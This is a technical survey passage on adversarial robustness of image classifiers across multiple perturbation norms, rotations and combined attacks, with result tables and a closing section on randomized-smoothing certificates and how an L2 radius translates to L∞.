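When Tramèr and Boneh kept the percentile $q$ constant during training, the network became robust only to perturbations of the corresponding sparsity. They therefore drew $q$ at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack, so a step changed between about 15 and about 614 values. Ten steps per training attack were too few, so they used 20. The attacks in the final evaluation had 100 steps and 20 restarts.

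### Transfer on ImageNet depends on the budgets

Comparing norms at one budget each can mislead, because the chosen budgets may allow a weak attack in one norm and a strong attack in another. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, therefore tested a range of budgets. They used a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at the full resolution of 224 by 224 pixels.

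They considered five types of perturbation. Besides L∞, L2 and L1, they included an elastic attack, which shifts pixels along a smooth field, and a JPEG attack, which limits the changes in the coefficients that JPEG compression computes from an image. With six or seven budgets for each type, this made 32 attacks. They trained networks on each type at various maximum budgets and then ran every attack on every network. Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing just any error, so the accuracies are not comparable with Tramèr and Boneh's.

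Kang and colleagues chose each attack's smallest budget so that training at it would hardly lower accuracy on ordinary images. They chose the largest so that the attack would either substantially lower the accuracy of even a network trained against it or alter the images enough to confuse people. To show why the range matters, they also presented a deliberately biased selection of budgets that made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did over the full ranges. An evaluator could make almost any norm look like the one in which a classifier is weakest by choosing a large budget for it.

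Even with good ranges, doubling the budget may strengthen one attack more than another. The researchers therefore drew only conclusions that hold however attack strength grows with the budget. One is that training on large elastic perturbations made networks more accurate against those perturbations but less accurate against all the other types. No change of scale can explain why accuracy rose against one type and fell against the others.

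They also found that training in L2 was slightly worse than training in L∞ against L∞ attacks, but better against everything else. The budgets help to explain this. They paired an L∞ budget of 1/255 with an L2 budget of 300/255, and doubled both up to 16/255 and 4,800/255. At this resolution $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so an L2 ball of radius 300/255 contains every L∞ perturbation up to

$$\frac{300/255}{388} \approx \frac{0.77}{255}.$$

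In each pair, the L2 ball therefore contains an L∞ ball with 77% of the radius used to train the L∞ network, along with many sparser perturbations. This makes good L∞ accuracy after L2 training less surprising. The finding might not hold at today's usual ImageNet budgets of 4/255 in L∞ and 2 in L2, where the L2 ball contains every L∞ perturbation only up to about 1.3/255, a third of the L∞ budget.

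The L1 results are less reliable, and probably overstate how robust the ImageNet networks were. Kang and colleagues used a Frank–Wolfe attack, which moves a shrinking fraction of the way towards the best corner of the L1 ball at each step. They considered it more principled than the elastic-net attack, but Tramèr and Boneh found it much weaker than sparse L1 descent on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the early steps have too much influence, which leaves the attack stuck near a poor solution.

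### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies newer networks, which start from much better training. It fine-tunes 40 pretrained networks from 19 architectures on six small image collections, using two training losses and three fine-tuning procedures, which gives 1,440 trained networks. The fine-tuning uses only L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Each network is then tested on unaltered images, common corruptions such as blur and snow, and perturbations in L∞ at the same budget, L2 at 2 and L1 at 75, for a total of 7,200 accuracies.

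The best network was ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network pretrained in the ordinary way on about 22,000 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy averaged 66% over the five kinds of test and six datasets (a total of 19.79 out of a possible 30). On two of the datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best networks exceeded 80% accuracy on every kind of test. These results look like far better transfer than the 16.4% on CIFAR-10.

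But much of the difference may come from the tests. The L1 budget of 75 is about six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, while these images have 49 times as many values, so the attacker can change each value by only about one-eighth as much on average. The datasets and pretraining also differ.

The attacks were also weaker than the usual AutoAttack procedure. AutoAttack normally runs all four of its attacks on each image and counts the image as wrong if any of them succeeds. The description in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* suggests that only one of the four was run on each test image, in rotation. If the four attacks on their own would leave accuracies of 40%, 45%, 50% and 65%, rotation would give about 50%, their average, while the usual procedure would give at most 40%.

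For each dataset, the study also ranks the networks by their accuracy on each test and computes the correlation between the rankings. After full fine-tuning, the average correlation was 0.80 over all networks, 0.85 for large ones and 0.61 for small ones. A high correlation means that the networks that do best on one test tend to do best on the others, but their accuracy can still differ greatly between tests. If every network's L1 accuracy were a tenth of its L∞ accuracy, the correlation between the two would still be 1. The average also includes results on unaltered images and common corruptions, so it partly reflects that better networks do better at everything.

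The rankings are more useful as a guide to design. Full fine-tuning for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) gave a total score 53% higher than training only the last layer. The TRADES loss usually did better than ordinary adversarial training, especially in large networks. TRADES trains on unaltered images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on an image and its perturbed copy. When fine-tuning was short or limited to the last layer, networks with adversarial pretraining did best.

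*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. All ten were entries for L∞ robustness at 8/255, with accuracies between 43% and 71%. It reports that accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower in the weakest norm than in L∞, and that L1 was the weakest norm for every network profiled.

The direction of the result agrees with other work, but the paper's figure of 23.5 points is hard to use. The abstract presents it as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, while the experiment gives 11.2 points for that gap. The 23.5 also appears as the result for one leading network. For L1 and L2, the paper lists several budgets without specifying which ones produced the figure. The largest L1 budget is 10, below the customary 12, and the only L1 attack is the elastic-net attack.

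Talluri's average drop of 23.5 points is the gap between the L∞ accuracy and the lowest of the separate accuracies. A drop in union accuracy would also count images that fail only in one of the other norms. Croce and Hein's L∞-trained ResNet-18 lost 40.4 points between L∞ and L1, at fully stated budgets and under stronger attacks. Talluri's average may therefore understate the loss considerably.

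### Training on every norm

For the last two networks in their CIFAR-10 table, Tramèr and Boneh used the same two training schemes as on MNIST. If $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ are the perturbations that the attacks in the different norms find for an image, the "avg" scheme minimises the first of these losses and the "max" scheme minimises the second:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x+\delta_i, y), \qquad \max_{i}\, L(\theta, x+\delta_i, y).$$

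For example, if the L∞ perturbation of an image gives a loss of 0.5 and the L1 perturbation a loss of 2, the avg scheme trains on both, while the max scheme trains only on the L1 perturbation. The max scheme therefore trains against the norm in which the network is currently weakest on that image.

On CIFAR-10, union accuracy was 61.1% with the max scheme and 59.4% with the avg scheme, compared with 16.4% for training in L∞ alone and 53.1% for training in L1 alone. At these budgets, most of the improvement over L∞ training comes from including L1, and training in both norms with the max scheme adds another eight points.

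Under attack, the max network is moderately less accurate than the specialists, by 5.3 points in L∞ and 3.7 in L1. A network that matched both specialists could have a union accuracy of up to 66.2%, about five points more than the max network. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changes. On the artificial task with one strong feature, by contrast, no classifier could do better against both attacks than one that ignores its input.

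The attacks also tend to defeat the same images. If failures in L∞ and L1 were independent, accuracies of 65.7% and 62.5% would give a union accuracy of about 41%. The actual union accuracy was 61.1%, so 94% of the images withstood either both attacks or neither. Tramèr and Boneh take this as a hint that some images are easier to classify robustly, whichever norm the attacker uses.

Tramèr and Boneh also found that both networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data but about 60% union accuracy on new images. They suggest that the networks may memorise more because they cannot find features that are robust in both norms. If so, more varied training data might help as much as a better loss.

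### Choosing the norm at each step

The max scheme runs each attack to the end and compares only the results. Maini and colleagues merged the attacks into one in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. Their method, multi steepest descent, tries a step in every norm and keeps whichever gives the highest loss:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\delta_p}\, L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y), \qquad \delta_p = \Pi_p\big(\delta^t + v_p\big), \quad p \in \{1, 2, \infty\}.$$

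Here $v_p$ is the steepest step in the norm $p$, and $\Pi_p$ moves the result back into the ball for that norm. The attack might start by changing every value slightly, then switch to changing a few values a lot if that raises the loss faster. The trainer then updates the network on the final perturbation, as in ordinary adversarial training.

Maini and colleagues reported a union accuracy of 47.0% on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. This is lower than Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1%, but the task is much harder because the L∞ budget is nearly twice as large, the L1 budget is about 50% larger, and the attacker can also use L2. The result predates the corrected L1 attack, so it may be too high.

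### Training only on L1 and L∞

Croce and Hein reduced the computation needed for training by leaving out L2. They trained on L1 and L∞ perturbations, the two extremes, and attacked each batch in only one of these norms, more often the one where the network was currently making more errors. Each batch therefore took about as much computation as in single-norm training.

A linear classifier shows why L2 robustness can follow from the other two. An attacker with a budget of $\epsilon_2$ in L2 can shift the score $w\cdot x + b$ by $\epsilon_2\|w\|_2$. Since $\|w\|_2^2 \le \|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$, a budget of $\epsilon_2 = \sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$ gives

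$$\epsilon_2\|w\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\big(\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1\big)\big(\epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty\big)}.$$

The two factors under the root are the shifts available to the L∞ and L1 attackers. Their geometric mean cannot exceed the larger of them, so one of those attackers can always do at least as much as the L2 attacker. With the customary CIFAR-10 budgets,

$$\sqrt{12 \times 8/255} \approx 0.61,$$

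which is more than the customary L2 budget of 0.5. A linear classifier that withstands the L1 and L∞ attacks on an image therefore withstands the L2 attack too.

Neural networks can be nearly linear over such small distances. Tramèr and Boneh found that their CIFAR-10 networks behaved roughly like locally linear classifiers under attacks that mix L1 and L∞ perturbations. The argument is weaker on ImageNet. With an L∞ budget of 4/255 and the L1 budget of 75 used in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, it covers L2 perturbations only up to about 1.08, little more than half the customary budget of 2. A defender who relies on L1 and L∞ robustness to cover L2 has to check that the product of the L1 and L∞ budgets is large enough.

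Croce and Hein also showed that three epochs of this training on CIFAR-10, or one on ImageNet, were enough to make a network already robust in one norm substantially robust in all three. With larger networks, they reached a union accuracy of more than 51% on CIFAR-10 at the usual budgets.

RAMP, a method that Jiang and Singh introduced in 2024, adds a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs under L∞ and L1 attacks. This discourages the network from becoming robust in one norm at the expense of the other. The penalty applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly under one of the attacks. To protect accuracy on unaltered images, RAMP also computes the update that ordinary training would make and adds the part that agrees with the adversarial update.

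A ResNet-18 trained from scratch with RAMP had 81.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and a union accuracy of 44.6% at the usual budgets. At the same budgets, Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 networks had union accuracies of 7.7% after L∞ training and 20.9% after L2 training. Training for several norms therefore raised union accuracy considerably, but the RAMP network still misclassified more than half the images under at least one attack.

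### Combining specialists

All these methods train one set of parameters to be robust in every norm. Separate classifiers, each trained in one norm, would avoid the compromise, but only if the defender could send each input to the right one. As Tramèr and Boneh point out, an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither type. An attacker can choose a perturbation that causes the input to be sent to the wrong classifier and also makes that classifier mislabel it.

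Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, try to limit this danger by using specialists that are not too specialised. They start with one network trained in L1 and another trained in L∞. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of these networks, the formula

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

describes a curve between them, each point of which is a complete network. Only $\omega$, which determines how the curve bends, is free. At each training step they pick a random point on the curve, attack the corresponding network with multi steepest descent, and adjust $\omega$ to reduce its loss.

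Along the finished curve, the networks near each end are most robust in that end's norm, and L2 robustness peaks at two points in between. This variety is useful, but a network at one end may be very weak in the other norm, so an attacker would try to get inputs sent to it. Zhang and Wang therefore score each sampled network by its accuracy in its worst norm and keep only those within two percentage points of the best score. From these they choose the network with the highest accuracy on unaltered images and the best one in each of the three norms.

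To avoid storing four whole networks, the method keeps separate copies of only the three layers in which the loss under attack is most sensitive to the parameters, and shares all the others. In each of these three layers, a small component called a router picks one of the four copies for each input. This arrangement is called a mixture of experts. A final round of training adjusts the routers and the separate copies, with a weight of 0.6 on the most damaging perturbations and 0.4 on unaltered images.

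The table gives the results on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The budgets are the usual ones for CIFAR-10, and the attacks come from AutoAttack. ERMC is an earlier method that selects a single network from a similar curve.

| Method | Clean | L1, 12 | L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% |
| Multi steepest descent | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% |
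| Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% |

Robust CurveMoE does best in every column. Its union accuracy is 2.37 points higher than the better baseline's on CIFAR-100, and 2.13 points higher on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with budgets of 75 in L1, 2 in L2 and 4/255 in L∞. These gains are small compared with the remaining error. Union accuracy on CIFAR-100 cannot exceed the 19.71% accuracy in L∞, so at least four images in five are misclassified under at least one attack. Accuracies on CIFAR-100 are lower than on CIFAR-10 at the same budgets mainly because 100 classes are much harder to tell apart than 10.

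The routers also complicate the evaluation. A small change to an image can send it through a different copy of a layer, and the gradient does not show when this will happen. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack, which gives some protection against overestimating robustness, but an attack designed to steer the routers would be a more severe test.

### What the training costs and leaves out

In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 training, an L∞ attack took 10 gradient steps and an L1 attack took 20, so training against both took three times as many attack steps as training against L∞ alone. For the avg scheme, they also had to halve the batch size to fit the perturbed images into memory, and then double the number of updates.

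In Robust CurveMoE, Zhang and Wang save time by updating only the 30% of the values in $\omega$ with the largest initial gradients. This cuts the time for training the curve by 36% and lowers accuracy by less than one point in each norm. Choosing 30% of the values at random lowers L∞ accuracy from 16.8% to 12.4%. Updating 50% instead of 30% takes hardly any longer, probably because the attacks take most of the time and need gradients through the whole network in either case. The full procedure for CIFAR-100 is still long, with 150 epochs for each of the two starting networks, 50 for the curve and 50 for the final stage.

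Croce and Hein's fine-tuning takes much less computation for a defender who already has a robust network. It also makes it practical to add robustness in another norm after release, but only once the defender knows which norm is missing.

None of these methods provides a proof of robustness. Union accuracy depends on the strength of every attack used, so one weak L1 attack can inflate it. Certified training for several norms gives firmer guarantees, usually at smaller perturbation budgets.

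The training also covers only the perturbations that the defender listed. Rotating an image by a few degrees does not stop a person from recognising it, but can move sharp edges across many pixels and change their values by far more than the usual L1, L2 or L∞ budgets allow. Adding more types of perturbation to the training does not automatically make a network safer, because the elastic attack of Kang and colleagues shows that robustness to one more type can reduce robustness to the others.

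## Rotations, and attacks that combine perturbation types

Shifting an image by a single pixel can exceed all the usual budgets at once. If a handwritten "1" is a white stroke 20 pixels high and three pixels wide, shifting it one pixel to the right turns a column of 20 pixels black on the left and another white on the right. This perturbation has a size of 40 in L1, 6.3 in L2 and 1 in L∞, while Tramèr and Boneh's budgets for MNIST are 10, 2 and 0.3. A three-pixel shift has a size of 120 in L1 and 11 in L2, yet anyone can still read the digit.

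Fainter edges have the same effect in colour photographs. If an edge with a contrast of 0.2 runs the full height of a CIFAR-10 image, shifting the image sideways by one pixel changes 96 values by 0.2 each. The change is 19 in L1, 2.0 in L2 and 0.2 in L∞, all above the usual budgets of 12, 0.5 and 0.031. A rotation moves each pixel in proportion to its distance from the centre, so rotating a 224-pixel photograph by five degrees moves the middle of each side by almost ten pixels.

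A pixel norm compares each position in one image with the same position in the other. People recognise an object largely by how its parts are arranged relative to one another, which a small rotation or shift preserves. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that two images look alike if they are close enough in a pixel norm, but can also look alike when they are far apart in it.

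### Searching over angles and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and then shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. This is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for their ImageNet photographs. If $(u,v)$ is the position of a pixel relative to the centre, it moves to

$$\big(u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u,\;\; u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v\big).$$

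The attacker chooses only an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, so a grid search is feasible. The grid has 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations, and the attack succeeds if the classifier gets any of them wrong. The search uses only the classifier's predictions and doesn't need gradients.

The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, under one random transformation, and under the grid search with shifts alone, rotations alone and both together.

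| Network | Unaltered | Random | Shifts | Rotations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.3% | 94.2% | 89.8% | 71.0% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L∞ training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 34.1% | 72.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |

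On MNIST, L∞ training reduced robustness, almost entirely because of shifts. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference. The L∞-trained network did slightly better against the full attack and slightly worse against shifts or rotations alone, but its initial accuracy was lower. Of the images each network originally got right, it still classified about a quarter correctly under rotations and a little under three-quarters under shifts.

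The harm on MNIST may not be general. When Tramèr and Boneh ran the same kind of attack on their own MNIST networks, accuracy fell to 0.0% after ordinary training and 0.2% after L∞ training. On CIFAR-10 they measured 5.9% and about 9%. In both studies, L∞ training gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts.

L∞ training can help against subtler spatial changes. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes StAdv, an attack that displaces pixels along a smooth field. An L∞-trained network kept 43.5% accuracy against it, compared with 5.3% for an L2-trained network and 69.8% for one trained on StAdv. The transfer was mostly one-way, since the StAdv-trained network had only 1.5% accuracy against L∞ noise.

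Gradient attacks are poor at finding rotations that fool a classifier. With 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on the angle and the shifts, Engstrom and colleagues reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 62.7%. Trying ten random transformations reduced it to 20.1%, and grid search to 2.8%. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so gradient ascent from one starting point usually stops at a low local maximum. In the L∞ ball, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar losses on every restart.

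Losing part of the image does not explain the errors either. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep every original pixel in view, and accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy under the full grid to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Training on the most damaging of ten random transformations of each image raised these figures to 97.3%, 69.2% and 52.8%, but took about six times as long as ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues also had the network classify several randomly transformed copies of each input and take a majority vote. The best combinations of training and voting reached 98%, 82% and 56% on the three datasets.

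### A strong pixel that can move

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 establishes a conflict between robustness to L∞ noise and robustness to small rotations or shifts. The artificial task is almost the same as in their L1 result, with one strong feature and many weak ones, but the features now form a grid of pixels and the strong one varies a little. Their worked example has at least 200 weak pixels. With exactly 200, each weak pixel has a mean of 0.14 or −0.14, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The strong pixel has a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The L∞ budget is 0.28, twice the magnitude of a weak pixel's mean.

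A classifier that uses only the strong pixel is wrong at most 8% of the time under L∞ noise, because a change of 0.28 rarely reverses the pixel's sign. But a shift of up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong pixel to any of 49 positions and put a weak one in its place. The weak pixels vary so much that when the strong pixel is near 1, some of its neighbours are almost always near −1. The attacker can shift one of those into the position the classifier uses, which gives it the wrong sign.

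A second classifier could ignore all 49 positions and add up the remaining weak pixels. Shifts cannot affect it, and it is wrong at most 5% of the time. But L∞ noise defeats it, because a change of 0.28 reverses the mean of every pixel it uses.

Theorem 2 covers every other classifier as well. If the attacker can move the strong pixel to $N$ positions, the average of the two error rates is at least

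$$\frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right).$$

The proof follows the one for L1 and L∞. After a well-chosen shift, an input of class $+1$ has a value typical of class $-1$ in the strong position and weak pixels typical of class $+1$. The L∞ attacker can give an input of class $-1$ the same appearance by changing its weak pixels. The match is not quite perfect because the displaced strong pixel is still nearby, but that pixel becomes harder to detect as the number of positions grows. For 49 positions, Tramèr and Boneh estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks, although each specialised classifier has an error below 10% against its own attack.

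The model treats a shift as a swap of two pixels among many that look alike. In a photograph, the pixels around a wheel or an ear move with it, so a network can learn to recognise the shape wherever it appears. The conflict should therefore be milder on real images, as Tramèr and Boneh found. On MNIST, a network trained only on L∞ noise had 91.4% accuracy against noise and 0.2% against rotations and shifts, while a network trained only on rotations and shifts had 0.0% against noise and 94.6% against rotations and shifts. Training on whichever attack was more damaging for each image gave 89.6% against noise and 85.6% against rotations and shifts, with a union accuracy of 83.8%. On CIFAR-10, this training raised union accuracy from 8.7%, with L∞ training alone, to 65.7%. A network that matched each single-attack network against the attack it was trained on could have reached a union accuracy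 of at most 91.4% on MNIST and 71.0% on CIFAR-10.

Part of the shortfall on CIFAR-10 looks avoidable. Rotating or shifting an image leaves black areas where the original picture no longer covers the frame, so a defender could send images with black areas to the network trained on rotations and all others to the one trained on noise. Tramèr and Boneh note that this would give the best possible average accuracy, about 77%, while their network trained on both attacks with equal weight averaged 73.0%. They suggest that adversarial training may be unable to find such a rule. Like other pairs of specialised networks, this pair would be a poor defence in practice, because an attacker could rotate an image slightly and then add noise.

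### Splitting one budget between two perturbations

Union accuracy lets the attacker choose the type of perturbation for each image but not mix types within an image. Tramèr and Boneh's affine attacker can mix them. For two sets of perturbations $S_1$ and $S_2$, this attacker picks a share $\beta$ between 0 and 1 and combines

$$r_1 \in \beta S_1 \quad\text{with}\quad r_2 \in (1-\beta)S_2.$$

For example, with $\beta = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the attacker could use up to half of each full budget, rotating an image by up to 15 degrees, shifting it by up to 1.5 pixels and adding L∞ noise of up to 2/255.

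If both perturbations come from norm balls and the classifier is linear, mixing them is no more effective than using the stronger one alone (Claim 3). Suppose the full L∞ budget can lower the score of the correct class by 3 and the full L1 budget can lower it by 2. Half of each lowers it by $1.5 + 1 = 2.5$, less than the 3 from L∞ alone. In general, the mixture's effect is a weighted average of the two separate effects, which cannot exceed the larger one. The same holds for a network that is linear within both balls around each image.

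This argument fails for rotations because their effect does not grow in proportion to the budget. On the task with the strong pixel, moving that pixel to the next position may lower the score as much as moving it anywhere else. Suppose an input has a score of 1.1, and the full noise budget and the best shift can each lower it by 1. Neither attack alone changes the answer. But if the best shift only swaps the strong pixel with its neighbour, it uses two of the 49 positions, about 4% of the budget. The attacker can use the other 96% for noise, which lowers the score by a further 0.96, to −0.86.

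By Theorem 4, such inputs exist for every linear classifier on this task that has all positive weights, with the largest on the strong pixel. The affine attacker is therefore strictly stronger than an attacker who must choose between noise and a shift, though the theorem does not show how much stronger.

Mixing two norms can help the attacker if the classifier is not linear. At budgets of 0.03 in L∞ and 3 in L1, the earlier classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature had a union accuracy of at least 65%. An affine attacker can use two-thirds of the L∞ budget to move the mean of every weak feature to zero, and a third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to zero. The altered input then contains no information about its class, so no classifier can be right more than half the time.

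Tramèr and Boneh tested affine attacks, which split the perturbation budget between two types of perturbation, on the networks they had trained on the more damaging of two attacks. To combine noise with a spatial change, they drew random rotations and shifts within reduced limits, ran an L∞ attack on each transformed image with the rest of the budget, and kept the result that was worst for the network.

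| Dataset and attacks | Attacker chooses one | Attacker mixes both |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ with rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ with L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Mixing noise with spatial changes lowered accuracy by 21 points on the MNIST network and almost ten on the CIFAR-10 network, without increasing the attacker's total budget. Mixing L1 and L∞ lowered it by only about three points, which Tramèr and Boneh treat as negligible. None of the networks had been trained on mixtures, and a finer search over rotations could further lower accuracy against the mixtures of noise and spatial changes.

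### Several full budgets at once

An attacker may also be able to use the full budget for each perturbation type on the same image. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees and then added L∞ noise of up to 0.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues normally classifies about nine in ten digits correctly under such noise, but its accuracy fell to 65%. An undefended network with rounded pixels also fell to 65%, from at least 88.6% without the rotation. Rotation alone caused errors on fewer than 5% of the digits. Flipping five random pixels as well reduced both networks' accuracy to below 50%. Rotation probably makes the noise more effective by blurring the edges of strokes, which leaves grey pixels that noise of 0.3 can push across a threshold.

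Engstrom and colleagues also added L∞ noise to rotated and shifted images. The combined loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses, which they took as further evidence that the two kinds of robustness are unrelated.

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combine up to six changes: hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, rotation and L∞ noise. The attack adjusts each change by gradient steps within its own range. The order of the changes also matters. Raising the brightness of a pixel with value 0.9 by 0.2 takes it to the maximum of 1, and multiplying by 0.8 to lower the contrast then gives 0.8. In the reverse order, the result is 0.92.

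Six changes can be applied in 720 orders, so the attack learns which order to use. It keeps a weight for each change in each position, blends the changes according to these weights, and adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss. It then chooses the single order that best fits the weights.

Hsiung and colleagues also trained networks on these attacks, starting from L∞-trained ones because training from scratch was unstable. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-50 networks when the attack learns the order.

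| Network | Unaltered | Five changes, no noise | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, composite training | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.1% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, L∞ training | 62.4% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, composite training | 60.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

Here L∞ training halved accuracy against the five changes other than noise, on both datasets. Composite training helped a great deal, but its accuracy figures are probably too high. The attack searches for the rotation by gradient steps, and this method missed most of the harmful rotations in tests by Engstrom and colleagues. The learned order of the changes mattered most when noise was included. Against all six changes, the composite-trained CIFAR-10 network had 21.8% accuracy with the learned order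 and 32.3% with a random order.

Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading L∞-robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and under the composite attack, with its perturbations applied in either a random or a learned order. The AutoAttack ranking had correlations of only 0.36 and 0.38 with the two composite-attack rankings, and they conclude that the usual L∞ evaluations are inadequate. But the two composite-attack rankings had a correlation of just 0.16 with each other. Much of the disagreement may therefore be noise, since nearly all the networks fail under the composite attack.

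Later work applies the same idea to other systems. *StyleAT* (2026) trains face-recognition networks on faces with visible edits and then adds faint PGD noise, because some attacks that appear to change only a face's visible attributes also introduce imperceptible noise. Adding the noise in training did not reduce robustness to an attack that seems to make only visible edits. *PBCAT* (2025) uses composite training to defend object detectors against attacks that someone could carry out physically.

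Combined changes can also arise without an attacker. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) trained one model of how brightness varies and another of how contrast varies, then chained them to produce training images of house numbers with both changes. Classifiers trained on these images were nearly 25% more robust than the baselines. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tested a system that estimates position and orientation from images by searching over rotation and contrast together. With rotations of up to 30 degrees and contrast multiplied by 0.4 to 2.5, the search reduced the system's survival rate to nearly zero.

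## Proofs of robustness stated in one norm

Robust accuracy measured by attacks can fall when somebody finds a better attack. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the classifier's answer on a particular input, so no future attack within that radius can succeed. But the radius is a distance in one norm, and the proof may guarantee very little in another.

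### Randomized smoothing

Most methods of certification analyse a network's layers, which becomes too slow or too imprecise for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the layers altogether. They take any classifier $f$, add random noise to the input many times, and answer with the class that $f$ chooses most often:

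$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input value. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed classifier $g$ gives the same answer under every perturbation with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

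The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 2.33 for 0.99 and −2.33 for 0.01. With noise of 0.5 and these two probabilities, the radius is $0.25 \times 4.65 \approx 1.16$.

The proof considers the base classifier that a perturbation would harm most. With two classes, the defender knows only that $f$ chooses class A on 99% of the noisy copies. A perturbation moves the centre of these copies. Among all classifiers that fit the 99%, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to this movement, 2.33 standard deviations from the original centre. If the centre moves by 0.5, which is one standard deviation, this classifier still assigns 91% of the copies to class A. After a move of 1.0 it assigns 63%, and after 1.16 exactly half. Any other base classifier that fits the 99% assigns at least these shares to class A.

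For a neural network, the defender has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the certificate can be wrong with a small probability that the defender chooses. Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is above 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at this noise level.

### The same radius in L1 and L∞

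By the norm inequalities, the L2 radius of 1.16 guarantees the same radius in L1 but only $1.16/\sqrt d$ in L∞. For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$ values, the L∞ radius is about 5.3/255, two-thirds of the usual budget. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, it is 0.76/255, less than one colour level.

The table shows Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, with the L∞ radius that each L2 radius guarantees. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given L2 radius.

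| L2 radius | Noise | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0/255 |

Covering the usual L∞ budget of 4/255 would require a certified L2 radius of 6.1. Even if the top two classes had probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, certifying that radius would take noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, when the range from black to white is 1.

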